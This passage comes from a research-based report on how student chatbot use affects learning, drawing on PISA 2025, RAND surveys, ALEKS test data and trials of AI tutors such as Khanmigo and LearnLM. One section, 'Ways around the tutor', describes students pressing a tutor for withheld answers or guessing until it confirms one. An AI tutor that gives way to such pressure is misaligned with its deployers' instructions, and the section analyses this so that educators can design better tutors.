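The American test results come from college students. New students usually take the placement test without supervision, practise on ALEKS, and then retake the test to qualify for a higher course. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed the second test. Because ALEKS adapts to each student, they avoided bias by using only the one question in every 30 that it had chosen at random. This left 6,698 supervised answers and 3,223 unsupervised ones from mid-2020 to the end of 2025.

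In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graphing problems. In unsupervised tests, they rose by 85%, presumably because some students used AI during the test. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25% fall in the odds means the chance of a right answer fell by less than 25%.

FutureEd reports that supervised students used to get about 80% of word problems right and now get about 60%, and calls this a fall of roughly 25% in the odds. It is a 25% fall in the proportion of right answers. The odds would have fallen by much more:

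at 80% correct, odds = 80 / 20 = 4

at 60% correct, odds = 60 / 40 = 1.5

fall in odds = (4 − 1.5) / 4 ≈ 63%

The paper's own estimate is a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer. If students had been getting 80% right, their odds would fall from 4 to 3, and they would now get 75% right. The margin of error runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, or from just under 80% correct to about 69%. FutureEd credits its chart to the paper's yearly averages, which don't make the same adjustments as the main estimate. A drop of about five percentage points is still worrying for students who have just practised the material, but it is a quarter of the drop in the news report.

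Rismanchian and colleagues go too far in arguing that only AI could explain why scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. The two changes could have different causes. Students might have used AI in unsupervised tests, and poorer reading skills after the pandemic might have made supervised word problems harder. A general decline in maths wouldn't explain the results, since performance on graphing problems held up, but a decline in reading would affect mainly word problems. The researchers found no downward trend before ChatGPT, which counts against the reading explanation, though their data cover only about two years before its release.

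The study also can't link a student's rushed practice to that student's later mistakes, because the practice times and the test answers come from different groups. Many of the college students had recently left high school, so some may have missed the practice there, but the data can't show how many.

Four of the study's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and so has an interest in how people see it. But the finding that students now learn less from practising on ALEKS does not favour the product.

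### Why grades may hide the damage

No school study has yet checked homework directly for AI writing and compared the results with exam scores, but a university study has. *Argus* (2026) presents software that scores students' homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2026, students with higher AI scores did worse on both midterms (correlations of about −0.52) and on the final exam (−0.31). A correlation of −1 would mean that exam scores fell exactly in line with AI scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. In 2022 and 2023, when few students had high AI scores, the correlation was near zero. This supports the link between outsourcing homework to AI and poor exam results, though students who were already struggling may have been more likely to use AI.

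*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), another university study, found a much smaller change. After ChatGPT's release, grades in courses where AI could do more of the work rose by an estimated 0.039 grade points relative to grades in courses where it could do less. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Grades can stay steady even when students learn less, because a course grade can include both homework and exams. In the Chinese county, AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered monthly exam scores by 20%. If schools had combined the two with equal weight into a single grade, it would have changed by (18 − 20) / 2 = −1%, which hardly anyone would have noticed.

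## Surveys and interviews with students, teachers and parents

Researchers have to ask students what they use AI for and whether it worries them, because school records of marks and homework times don't show this. The largest survey is part of PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which the OECD runs every few years to compare 15-year-olds around the world. By the OECD's count, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. They sat tests in science, maths and reading and answered a questionnaire, which included questions about AI for the first time.

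### What 15-year-olds use chatbots for

The questionnaire asked how often students used AI chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* compares the answers of Scottish pupils with the OECD average:

| Share of students who use AI | Scotland | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| At least weekly "to help me learn" | 29.8% | 45.5% |
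| At least weekly for first research on a new topic | 16.1% | 31.2% |
| At least weekly to summarise a text they have to read | 15.5% | 29.7% |
| At least weekly to draft texts for writing assignments | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| Never or almost never for any of these | 32.0% | 14.0% |

Only about one student in five uses AI almost every day, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Use varies widely by country. Schleicher's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that 52% of students in Viet Nam have AI draft texts at least weekly. In Japan, almost 40% never use AI for schoolwork.

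The most popular purpose, help with learning, is the vaguest. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and one who asks it to fill in a worksheet on the topic could both say it helps them learn. Drafting is more specific, but students may underreport it because many schools forbid it.

### AI use and science scores

The OECD compared these answers with students' science scores:

| Purpose | How scores varied with AI use |
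|---|---|
| Drafting texts | Students who never did this scored highest |
| Summarising and research | Students who never did this scored highest. Among users, those who did it between once a month and twice a week scored highest |
| "To help me learn" | Weekly users scored about the same as students who never did this. Almost-daily users scored lower, and so did those who did it twice a month or less |

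For the three specific tasks, the OECD puts the average lead of non-users at around 20 points, which it treats as roughly a year of schooling. The widest reported gap is for drafting. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), students who never or almost never drafted with AI scored 509, and those who did so almost every day scored 481, after adjusting for family background. The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that one standard deviation was 100 points:

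gap = (509 − 481) / 100 = 0.28 SD

That is somewhat larger than the loss in the Turkish trial, but the Turkish researchers randomly chose which classes had the chatbot, while the 15-year-olds in PISA decided for themselves whether to use AI. Students who struggle with writing may be the most likely to have AI do it, and they would probably have scored lower in science anyway. The OECD tested each student only once, so unlike Strömberg and colleagues in China, it can't check whether the daily users were behind before they started using AI.

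Students who never use AI for schoolwork score higher than those who do, even though the non-users tend to be poorer and poorer students usually score lower, so family income doesn't explain the gap. But students from equally wealthy families can differ in how well they read or how much they like school, and adjusting for income doesn't account for those differences.

The scores of the lightest users are good evidence that such differences matter. Students who had AI summarise a text once or twice a year scored lower in science than those who never did, and also lower than those who did it weekly. Two summaries a year can't have affected anyone's science score much, so these students must have differed from the others in some other way.

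Careless answers could explain part of the gap. The question about AI had five possible answers, from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day", and four of them count as using AI. A student who ticks boxes at random would be classed as a user four times out of five, and would probably rush the science test too. Schleicher reports that students in OECD countries said they made less effort on the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Nobody has estimated how large this effect could be.

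The results for moderate use are just as hard to interpret. The *Fortune* article *AI is hurting student test scores* (Hong, 2026) suggests there may be a "Goldilocks effect". But the OECD also found that weekly users were generally the most motivated to learn, whatever they used AI for. Motivated students may both do well in science and use a chatbot sensibly, in which case cutting down from daily to weekly use would not raise a student's score. The Star reports that weekly users of AI "to help me learn" did better than everyone else, including non-users, while the OECD calls weekly users and non-users similar after adjusting for family background. That adjustment may explain the difference, since it raises the scores of the poorer non-users relative to the rest.

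The gap also changes direction between countries. Students who regularly had AI draft their texts scored 29 points lower than other students in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. This seems more likely to be because different kinds of students use AI in each country than because students in Thailand use it in a way that helps them. For instance, regular users in Thailand may be the ones with a good internet connection at home.

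Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower science scores, but differences in AI use account for only 16% of the variation in scores between countries. Singapore, Japan and Estonia all have high scores, but Singapore encourages AI in schools while Japan and Estonia use it less. The OECD suggests that countries with weak results may have taken up AI faster to try to catch up, which would mean low scores led to AI use.

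### Did AI lower the world's test scores?

Hong writes that AI "has led to a decline" in skills and scores. The OECD does not claim this, and the timing of the score changes fits it poorly. Average reading and maths scores in OECD countries were falling well before ChatGPT came out. The OECD (2026) describes the average science score as stable between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots spread.

Stable scores don't rule out harm, though. Suppose that the 28.8% of students who draft with AI at least weekly had each lost 20 points because of it:

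fall in the average = 0.288 × 20 ≈ 6 points

The actual average fell by 3 points. Some recovery from the pandemic could easily have hidden the other 3, or AI could have had no effect. Even a harm large enough to worry any parent would barely show in an international average after three years.

Reading fell much more, by 14 points in the same three years, and students did especially badly on long texts. Schleicher links this to skimming on screens and reading less for pleasure. Using a chatbot to summarise set texts could make the problem worse by removing some of the long reading that remains. But he also points out that most of the earlier falls had appeared when children of the same generations were tested at age 9 or 10, before they could have used a chatbot.

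Students in OECD countries also told PISA that they did about 1.4 hours of homework a day in 2025, which the OECD calculates is 11% less than in 2022. We would expect this drop if some students were outsourcing homework, as they appear to have done in the Chinese county, or if teachers were setting less of it, perhaps because they no longer trust the work students hand in. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

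### Lessons in judging AI answers

About six in ten students said their teachers had asked them to assess the quality of AI-generated information. The Star reports that, among students who use AI every day, those who regularly did such tasks scored 13 points higher in science than the others. The OECD has drawn attention to this result, which is appealing because it suggests that schools could protect heavy users by teaching them to be critical of AI output.

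The evidence for that is thin. Richer students were more likely to have had these lessons, and they tend to score higher in science for many other reasons. In a footnote, the OECD reports no average link across all students between assessing AI output and science scores after adjusting for the wealth of students and their schools. The footnote doesn't cover daily users separately, so the lessons could still benefit them. Tasks in which students judged online information in general were still linked to higher scores after the adjustment. That may be because schools have more practice at teaching this skill, since about eight in ten students had done such tasks.

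The benefit of the lessons is unproven, but if they work, richer students are benefiting more, and the OECD warns of a new divide.

Most students already agree with the principle behind these lessons. Across the OECD, 83% said people should check information from one source against other reliable sources before accepting it. Schleicher takes this as a sign that most students do check, but the statement was about what people should do. The high-school students who hardly ever questioned the chatbot in the reading experiment might well have agreed with it too.

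### Distraction in science lessons

The OECD also asked how often digital devices distracted students in science lessons. On average, 11.4% of students said this happened in every lesson, 17.1% in most lessons, 32.3% in some lessons and 39.2% never or almost never. Fewer than 10% of students in Japan and Korea reported distraction in most or every lesson, compared with 57% in Uruguay.

After adjusting for family background, students who reported frequent distraction scored 11 points (about 0.11 SD) lower than those who reported none. This gap is less than half the one for drafting with AI. Slightly more students reported distraction in OECD schools without phone bans or guidelines on devices. Causation could again run either way, because classes that find science hard may turn to their phones more readily.

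These figures cover smartphones, websites and apps of every kind, so they don't measure how much AI distracts students. In 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, 30% of students reported the same level of distraction in maths lessons. The school subjects differ, but there is no sign here that chatbots greatly added to the distraction from games and messages.

The question also did not measure the diverted attention that observers saw in the Chinese art class, since children puzzling over how to word a request would probably say they had been working. To measure it in a survey, researchers would need to ask how much of the lesson students spent getting the software to do what they wanted.

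### American students use AI more and worry more

RAND, an American research organisation, has asked the same kinds of questions several times, so its surveys can show change. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, present the results from December 2025. The survey had 1,214 respondents aged 12 to 29, according to MeriTalk SLG, so the overall figures include college students. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, gives the results for schools:

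| | Earlier in 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-school students using AI for homework | 30% (May) | 46% |
| High-school students using AI for homework | 49% (May) | 60% |
| Middle-school students worried about critical thinking | 48% (February) | 68% |
| High-school students worried about critical thinking | 55% (February) | 65% |

K-12 Dive reports 63% instead of 60% for high-school homework use. The difference hardly matters, because each age group contained only a few hundred people. If there were 400 high-school students, chance alone could move each figure by about 5 points either way. The increases among younger students are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point rise in worry among high-school students is less certain.

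High-school students most often used AI to brainstorm and to get better explanations of assignments (37% each), while middle-school students most often used it to look up facts (32%). Heather Schwartz, who co-wrote the report, worries even about brainstorming with AI, because students no longer have to face a blank page and find a first step themselves. Her concern is consistent with the research on generating answers, and it applies to an activity that few students regard as cheating. Only 45% of respondents thought that even getting homework answers from AI was cheating.

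A Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork and 10% relied on them heavily, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. Pew's figure for 2024 was 26%, but that question covered only ChatGPT, so some of the apparent increase comes from counting more products.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about technology, commissioned a survey of 1,017 teenagers in spring 2026. The teenagers used AI for direct answers nearly as often as for brainstorming or checking their work. Its report *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) finds that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and classes nearly two-thirds of those users as offloading critical thinking. That would be around 45% of all American teenagers, though whether they are learning less depends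 on which parts of the work they leave to AI.

### What students' worries can tell us

More students are using AI for homework, and more of them also think it is harmful. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 78% of students who didn't use AI said it harmed critical thinking, as did 60% of those who used it.

A student with three assignments due tomorrow can believe that outsourcing one of them is bad for their thinking and still do it. Heather Schwartz also describes the belief as one about "students' critical-thinking skills", so a student who holds it could think that AI harms other people. In the Turkish trial, students who had learned less with the chatbot didn't realize it when researchers asked about their own exam. People may recognize the risk more easily in general than in work they have just finished.

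Students' worry could also come from the warnings they hear about AI from teachers, parents and the news, and a survey can't separate those warnings from what students have noticed themselves. "Just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof", Heather Schwartz told Prothero. The surveys are better evidence that many students would listen to a teacher who wanted to limit AI than that AI harms their thinking. When a school explains why an assignment has to be done without AI, students will often already suspect the reason.

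Only about a third of middle- and high-school students told RAND that their school had a rule on AI for homework, and fewer than one in ten said their school allowed it. High-school students were more likely to say that it depended on the teacher, and 64% of them worried about being accused of using AI to cheat.

### Teachers and parents

Teachers disagree about how AI affects learning. In one survey of science and mathematics teachers, 34% saw a negative effect, 30% saw a positive one, and more than a third chose neither.

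Both groups could be right about their own classes, since a teacher whose students question a chatbot together during a lesson sees something different from one who marks homework a chatbot wrote. Teachers may also miss a slow decline like the one in the Chinese county. Their answers are therefore more useful for finding out how AI is changing lessons than for measuring its effect on learning.

Parents at first seemed more worried than students. In an earlier RAND report, *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), 61% of parents agreed that greater use of AI would harm students' critical thinking, compared with 55% of high-school students, 48% of middle-school students and 22% of school district leaders. By December, the share of students who agreed had risen above 61%.

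Unlike a teacher marking the finished work, parents can see how long homework takes and whether their child can explain it afterwards. But few can compare their child with one who doesn't use AI, so their answers measure how worried they are rather than how much harm AI does.

### The Brookings premortem

Surveys with fixed answers can only reveal problems their designers thought of. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took a more open approach in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (January 2026), consulting 505 people in 50 countries, including students, teachers and parents, and reviewing more than 400 studies. It concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits.

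They called their method a premortem. People imagine early in a project that it has failed and work out what could have gone wrong, while there is still time to prevent it. Staff at a school about to buy a chatbot for every pupil, for example, might imagine that three years later reading scores have dropped. Those who would hesitate to criticise the plan can then suggest causes, such as pupils no longer reading whole chapters or nobody having time to look at the chat logs.

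Interviews can reveal problems that a test would miss, as they did with the children in the dragon-making class. If people in very different school systems describe the same problem unprompted, it probably isn't specific to one classroom.

Interviews are much weaker evidence on whether the risks outweigh the benefits. Judging that requires knowing how common each risk and benefit is and how much it matters, and 505 people in 50 countries is an average of about ten per country. People who agree to talk about AI in schools may also have stronger views than those who don't. In a premortem, participants look for ways a project could fail, so they will list many risks even if the project is likely to go well.

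The 400 studies could make up for this if they were strong enough. If they were no better than the papers in the Stanford database, only about a dozen would offer strong causal evidence, though a careful selection should contain more. The verdict is consistent with the Turkish and Chinese results for students who let a chatbot do their practice. But its reliability as a judgement on all uses of AI in schools depends heavily on how the researchers weighed effects that nobody has measured on the same scale, such as the time teachers save and the practice pupils lose.

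Some people would say that schools can hold back on AI without a complete assessment of its effects. Schleicher compares AI in education with a new vaccine, which few countries would give to millions of children without rigorous trials. The comparison works well for software that a ministry or school district buys. It works less well for the chatbots that students use most, because no school chose to introduce them and students can use them at home whatever the school decides.

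## Trials of AI tutors built to hold back answers

Researchers have run randomised trials of several AI tutors that schools can buy. The companies that make these tutors hope to prevent copying by withholding answers. The largest trials have found small or no gains in maths, and many students with access to a tutor barely used it.

### How such a tutor works

An AI tutor usually runs on the same kind of model as a general-purpose chatbot. The main difference is in text that the student never sees. As with GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, the software instructs the model to withhold the final answer, and can also give it the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem.

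*Launched*, an announcement from Eedi, a London company with a maths platform for schools, describes one way to give an AI tutor the common mistakes. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, and Eedi has linked each wrong option to a particular misconception. When a student picks a wrong option, the software sends the AI the question and the likely misconception.

Take the equation 3(x − 4) = 9. Some students multiply the x by 3 but forget to multiply the 4:

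3x − 4 = 9, so 3x = 13 and x = 13/3

The correct working is 3x − 12 = 9, so 3x = 21 and x = 7. A teacher can supply this solution with a note that 13/3 probably means trouble with the bracket. The replies below are invented:

| What the student types | Plain chatbot's reply | AI tutor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Only the equation | Multiplies out the bracket, solves the equation and gives x = 7 | Asks what the student would do first |
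| "I got 13/3" | Points out the mistake and gives the full solution | Asks the student to write 3(x − 4) without the bracket |
| "Just tell me" | Gives x = 7 | Asks how many 4s there are in three lots of (x − 4) |

If the student is still stuck, the tutor might show that 2(y − 5) becomes 2y − 10 and then return to the original equation. Each hint gives away a little more, so a good tutor checks a new attempt before offering the next one. When the student reaches x = 7, the tutor should set a similar equation, such as 5(x − 2) = 20, and give no help with it, because the student may have answered each small question without seeing how the steps fit together.

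Teachers can also learn from reading the conversations. They might find that half the class has trouble with brackets, or that one student types "idk" to everything.

### Ways around the tutor

Some students press AI tutors for the answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives paraphrased examples of student messages to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, such as "whats the answer" and "just give me it I already got it wrong". Only an instruction to the model stops the tutor from giving answers, so a student may sometimes get it to give one anyway.

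Students can also get answers by guessing. In another of their examples, a student asked whether an angle was 60 degrees, and Khanmigo confirmed it before asking for the reasoning. This student could explain the answer, but one who couldn't might keep guessing until Khanmigo confirmed a number, which would take at most four tries on a question with four options.

Students can get around a tutor even more easily by pasting the equation into ChatGPT, which no tutor can prevent. Most of the trials took place in supervised sessions, where students have less chance to do this, so the same tutors could be less effective for homework.

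### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight.

In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial maths, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor. All students took MAP, a standardised test the district already used every term.

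| | Effect over the school year | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| 2025–26 | 0.08 SD | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Both years combined | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.13 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined effect would be a little over half a point. The programme may have worked better in its second year, when students practised more, but the difference between years could easily be due to chance.

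The study also gives a figure of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved enough, and the researchers rightly kept them in the analysis, since dropping them would have removed many of those who had gained most. As a result, the students in the second-year average were in the sessions only about 60% of the time:

effect of a full year = 0.084 / 0.6 ≈ 0.14 SD

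This calculation assumes that the programme had no effect on students' scores after they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

Khan Academy also uses MAP scores to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. As a useful check, the researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's annual test, which has no such link to the platform.

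### How seldom students used Khanmigo

For 563 students in the second year, the researchers could match messages to the exercises students were working on. Of these students, 96% tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in only 17% of sessions that included a mistake. When students did write to it after a mistake, the median conversation contained three student messages.

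| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The short replies are hard to interpret. A student who answers "48" may be making minimal effort or just answering Khanmigo's question. The third row is more informative, since only about one message in seven contained a question or reasoning about maths.

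In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, so the extra click was probably not what had put them off. Asking for help requires students to notice what they don't understand and put it into words, which the children in the Chinese art class found difficult too. Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged that for most students Khanmigo had been "a non-event", and the organisation has since redesigned it to join in automatically during practice.

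### Practice or tutoring?

Khan Academy's exercises may explain the whole gain. In the second year, students in the programme averaged 10.8 hours of practice before their tests. An earlier study of the platform without Khanmigo estimated that an hour of practice was worth 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the most efficient classrooms. That predicts a gain without any AI of between:

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

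10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

The observed gain of 0.084 SD falls within this range. But the earlier study was not a randomised trial, and the margin of error in Tennessee is too wide to rule out a modest contribution from the tutor.

Another piece of evidence from Oreopoulos and Low seems weaker. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. If a tutor helps, it presumably does so by helping students master skills, so controlling for those skills would remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

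A more direct trial of the AI tutor, in one class in the same district, randomly varied whether students had it and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the effects were positive but small, and one class has too few students to measure them well.

The programme cost about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars. A school that already runs remedial sessions could reasonably pay for the programme, mainly because the exercises seem to work.

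### A reading tutor that many children never opened

In Tennessee, the sessions were compulsory and an adult was in the room, so students at least did the exercises. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which students did not do even that. The trials gave 355 children in two American school districts, most of them from poor families, scheduled time to use an AI reading platform.

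The researchers randomly assigned some children to work alone and others in small groups with a human tutor. The tutors encouraged the children, fixed technical problems and talked with them about how the session had gone, but did not teach reading. In the after-school programme the tutors were staff, and in the other district they were middle-school students who did well in English.

| | After school, grades 1 to 5 | During school, grades 1 to 3 |
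|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Their average use per week | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a human tutor | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra stories read per week with a human tutor | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The platform's provider recommends using it for at least 30 minutes a week. The human tutors' sessions set aside only half that time for it. The tutors still increased use, but only by about 22 minutes in one district and 98 minutes in the other over the whole trial, and reading scores did not improve. The children who used the platform tended to be better readers than those who did not, and fewer of them received special education.

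The trials provide little evidence on whether the AI teaches reading well. All the children had access to it, so the researchers were comparing children with and without a human tutor. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. The researchers also don't know why use was so low. Some children may have found the platform dull, or their teachers may have given them something else to do.

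Use can be higher when teachers set the work. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on Goblins, a maths platform that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half the students solved at least two problems a week. Education researchers often find that only about 5% of students use learning software as much as its makers recommend. The Goblins share is much higher, but two problems a week is a low bar, and only 6% of the students used the platform for half an hour a week.

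Students who did at least two Goblins problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned, so more motivated students may have both used Goblins more and learned more anyway. Motivation probably explains some of the gap, since nearly 11 hours of practice in Tennessee raised scores by less than 0.11 SD.

### After-school lessons in Nigeria

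The World Bank reports a gain of 0.31 SD from an after-school AI programme in Nigeria, about five times the yearly effect in Tennessee. But that is the effect of the whole programme, which gave students extra learning time and guidance from teachers as well as a chatbot.

According to Oreopoulos and Low, human tutoring programmes raise scores by an average of about 0.3 SD, almost the same as the gain in Nigeria, so a gain of this size is possible without AI. The comparison doesn't show that AI added nothing in Nigeria, because a teacher with a full classroom can't give each student as much attention as a personal tutor would.

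If the same teachers had run the same sessions with textbooks instead of a chatbot, and scores had risen by 0.2 SD, the AI would account for 0.11 SD of the 0.31 SD gain. If scores had risen by only 0.05 SD, the AI would account for 0.26 SD. Researchers would need to run both kinds of session to measure the AI's share. The Tennessee trial avoided part of this problem because Khan Academy replaced other remedial maths. Attendance was about 94% in both groups, so extra lessons can't explain the Tennessee gain.

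The effects could also depend on the quality of ordinary lessons. Older practice software, without generative AI, has had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where students who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp twice a week gained about 0.36 SD. Schools where students already get good feedback would probably gain less from either programme.

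### Human tutors who use AI

Some systems leave a person in charge of what the student reads. Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers tested in 2024, gives suggestions to a human tutor during an online lesson, and the student never talks to the AI. One of its developers told Education Week (2024) that many tutors are novices who need help during lessons as well as training beforehand. The team worked with FEV, a virtual tutoring company. According to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates social programmes, the trial took place in a large school district in the southern United States.

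Tutor CoPilot, which makes suggestions to human tutors, raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained most. Students can't press the AI for an answer, although the tutor could still pass on too much of what it suggests. Schools also have to pay the human tutor, so they save less money than they would with an AI tutor.

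*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial by Eedi and Google of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When students got the first question on a topic wrong, some saw a written hint, and the others had a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

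| Share of students who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on a second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Got any question after the help right | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56% | 61% | 66% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning because students had to answer a new question on their own. LearnLM did better than the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty is −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. Because the next topic followed directly from the previous one, the result doesn't show what students remembered weeks later.

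The 17 human tutors approved 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They mostly corrected its manner and timing. The largest group of edits, 44%, adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because the AI kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor said a typical child asked to explain a correct answer would reply, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

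A tutor that always answers a question with another question can thus discourage students, and in ordinary use there may be nobody to step in. Cognitive load theory gives another reason for concern, since a beginner who is missing a basic idea may learn more from a full solution than from another hint. The Eedi trial did not compare LearnLM's questions with worked examples, so it can't show whether this is true.

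### The larger Eedi trial

In 2026, Eedi and Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with more students and an independent maths test. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports the results for 1,179 students at 10 British schools. They used Eedi for one lesson a week from April to July, with a teacher in the room. Whenever a student made a mistake, one of four things happened, depending on the student's group:

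- videos and further practice, with no conversation
- a text chat with an expert human tutor
- a chat with the AI tutor
- a chat with the AI tutor, which also had a summary of the student's past mistakes and work habits

A human tutor approved every AI message. Students who had any of the three kinds of chat got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% for those who had only videos and practice. Students did about as well with the AI as with human tutors, and the summary of past mistakes made little difference. The summary may have been unnecessary because the AI already had the likely misconception behind each wrong answer.

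After 10 weeks, students with an AI tutor had gained about as much on Star Maths, a broad standardised test, as students without a tutor, and those with human tutors had gained slightly less. The researchers think the tutored students covered less material in more depth. This is plausible, because each conversation about a mistake left less time for other problems. Other trials show the same kind of gap, with students doing better a minute after getting help but no better on a later test.

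Human tutors didn't raise Star Maths scores either, so the lack of improvement isn't specific to AI. Students had ten lessons of about half an hour each and spent only part of that time chatting. Five hours of lessons may be too little to change scores on a test that covers so much of the curriculum.

The trial could also have missed a small gain. Its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), gives about a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups. Comparisons with the group without a tutor were no more precise, because that group was smaller than either AI group. The trial would probably have missed an effect like the 0.06 SD in Tennessee. Eedi had announced a trial with 1,525 students, but only 916 sat both tests, and the missing students may have differed from the rest.

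Girls with a tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without one, while boys with a tutor did worse than boys without one, especially when the tutor was human. The researchers suggest that some boys may have felt discouraged when every mistake led to a conversation. They call this tentative, and it should remain tentative until another trial finds the same pattern, because chance differences are more likely when students are split into smaller groups.

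Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published in December 2026, reports that AI maths tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human teaching. Eedi's results don't necessarily contradict this, because a person could correct its AI's replies before students saw them. According to The 74, Eedi began another trial in September with more than 15,000 students, in which the AI talks to students directly and a human steps in only if a conversation goes wrong.

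### Preventing harm and producing learning

A tutor that withholds answers could prevent the harm of copying and still teach students no more than a textbook would. The best evidence that it prevents harm is still the trial in Turkey, where students did worse in exams after practising with a plain chatbot but not after practising with one that gave hints. The Tennessee and Eedi trials had no group with a plain chatbot, so they can't confirm that withholding answers prevents harm. Students with AI tutors did not fall behind overall in either trial, which is reassuring, but they were working in supervised sessions. The protection disappears if students do their homework with another chatbot.

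There is less evidence that holding back answers produces learning. The gains in Tennessee could all have come from the exercises, and Eedi found no gain on its broad test. A tutor that withholds an answer leaves the work to the student, who can still avoid it by giving up or typing "idk".

*AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a trial that tried to get students to do more of that work. For five months, more than 700 students at ten high schools took a course that involved writing code, with the same lectures and AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems. For the other half, software chose each problem based on their earlier attempts and conversations with the tutor. The second group scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam without AI, and beginners gained most.

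Both groups had the tutor, so the gain came from the choice of problems, and the trial can't show whether the tutor itself helped. Students with the adaptive sequence did not complete more problems or get harder ones, but they spent more time working and made more attempts. This fits Bailey's conclusion that AI works when it supports "productive struggle".

The EEF, an English charity that funds education research, is recruiting schools for trials in 2027 that should better distinguish whether holding back answers prevents harm from whether it adds to learning. In one, Year 10 students will revise science with the guided mode of Copilot or Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI, then take a test without help one or two weeks later. If the guided group beats the standard group but only matches the group without AI, holding back answers will have prevented harm without adding to learning.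 In another, Year 9 students will use Gemini's guided mode for maths homework over six weeks, then take a test in class. They may well have access to another chatbot at home, so this trial will come closer to the conditions in which most copying happens.

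## Changing assignments and teaching

Teachers can't stop students from opening another chatbot at home, but they can decide what work to set, where students do it and what earns marks. Most American states have published guidance on AI for schools, but it contains few concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating, according to *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026). Researchers have tested only some of the measures that teachers are trying, often on university students or other adults.

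### Attempting the work before using AI

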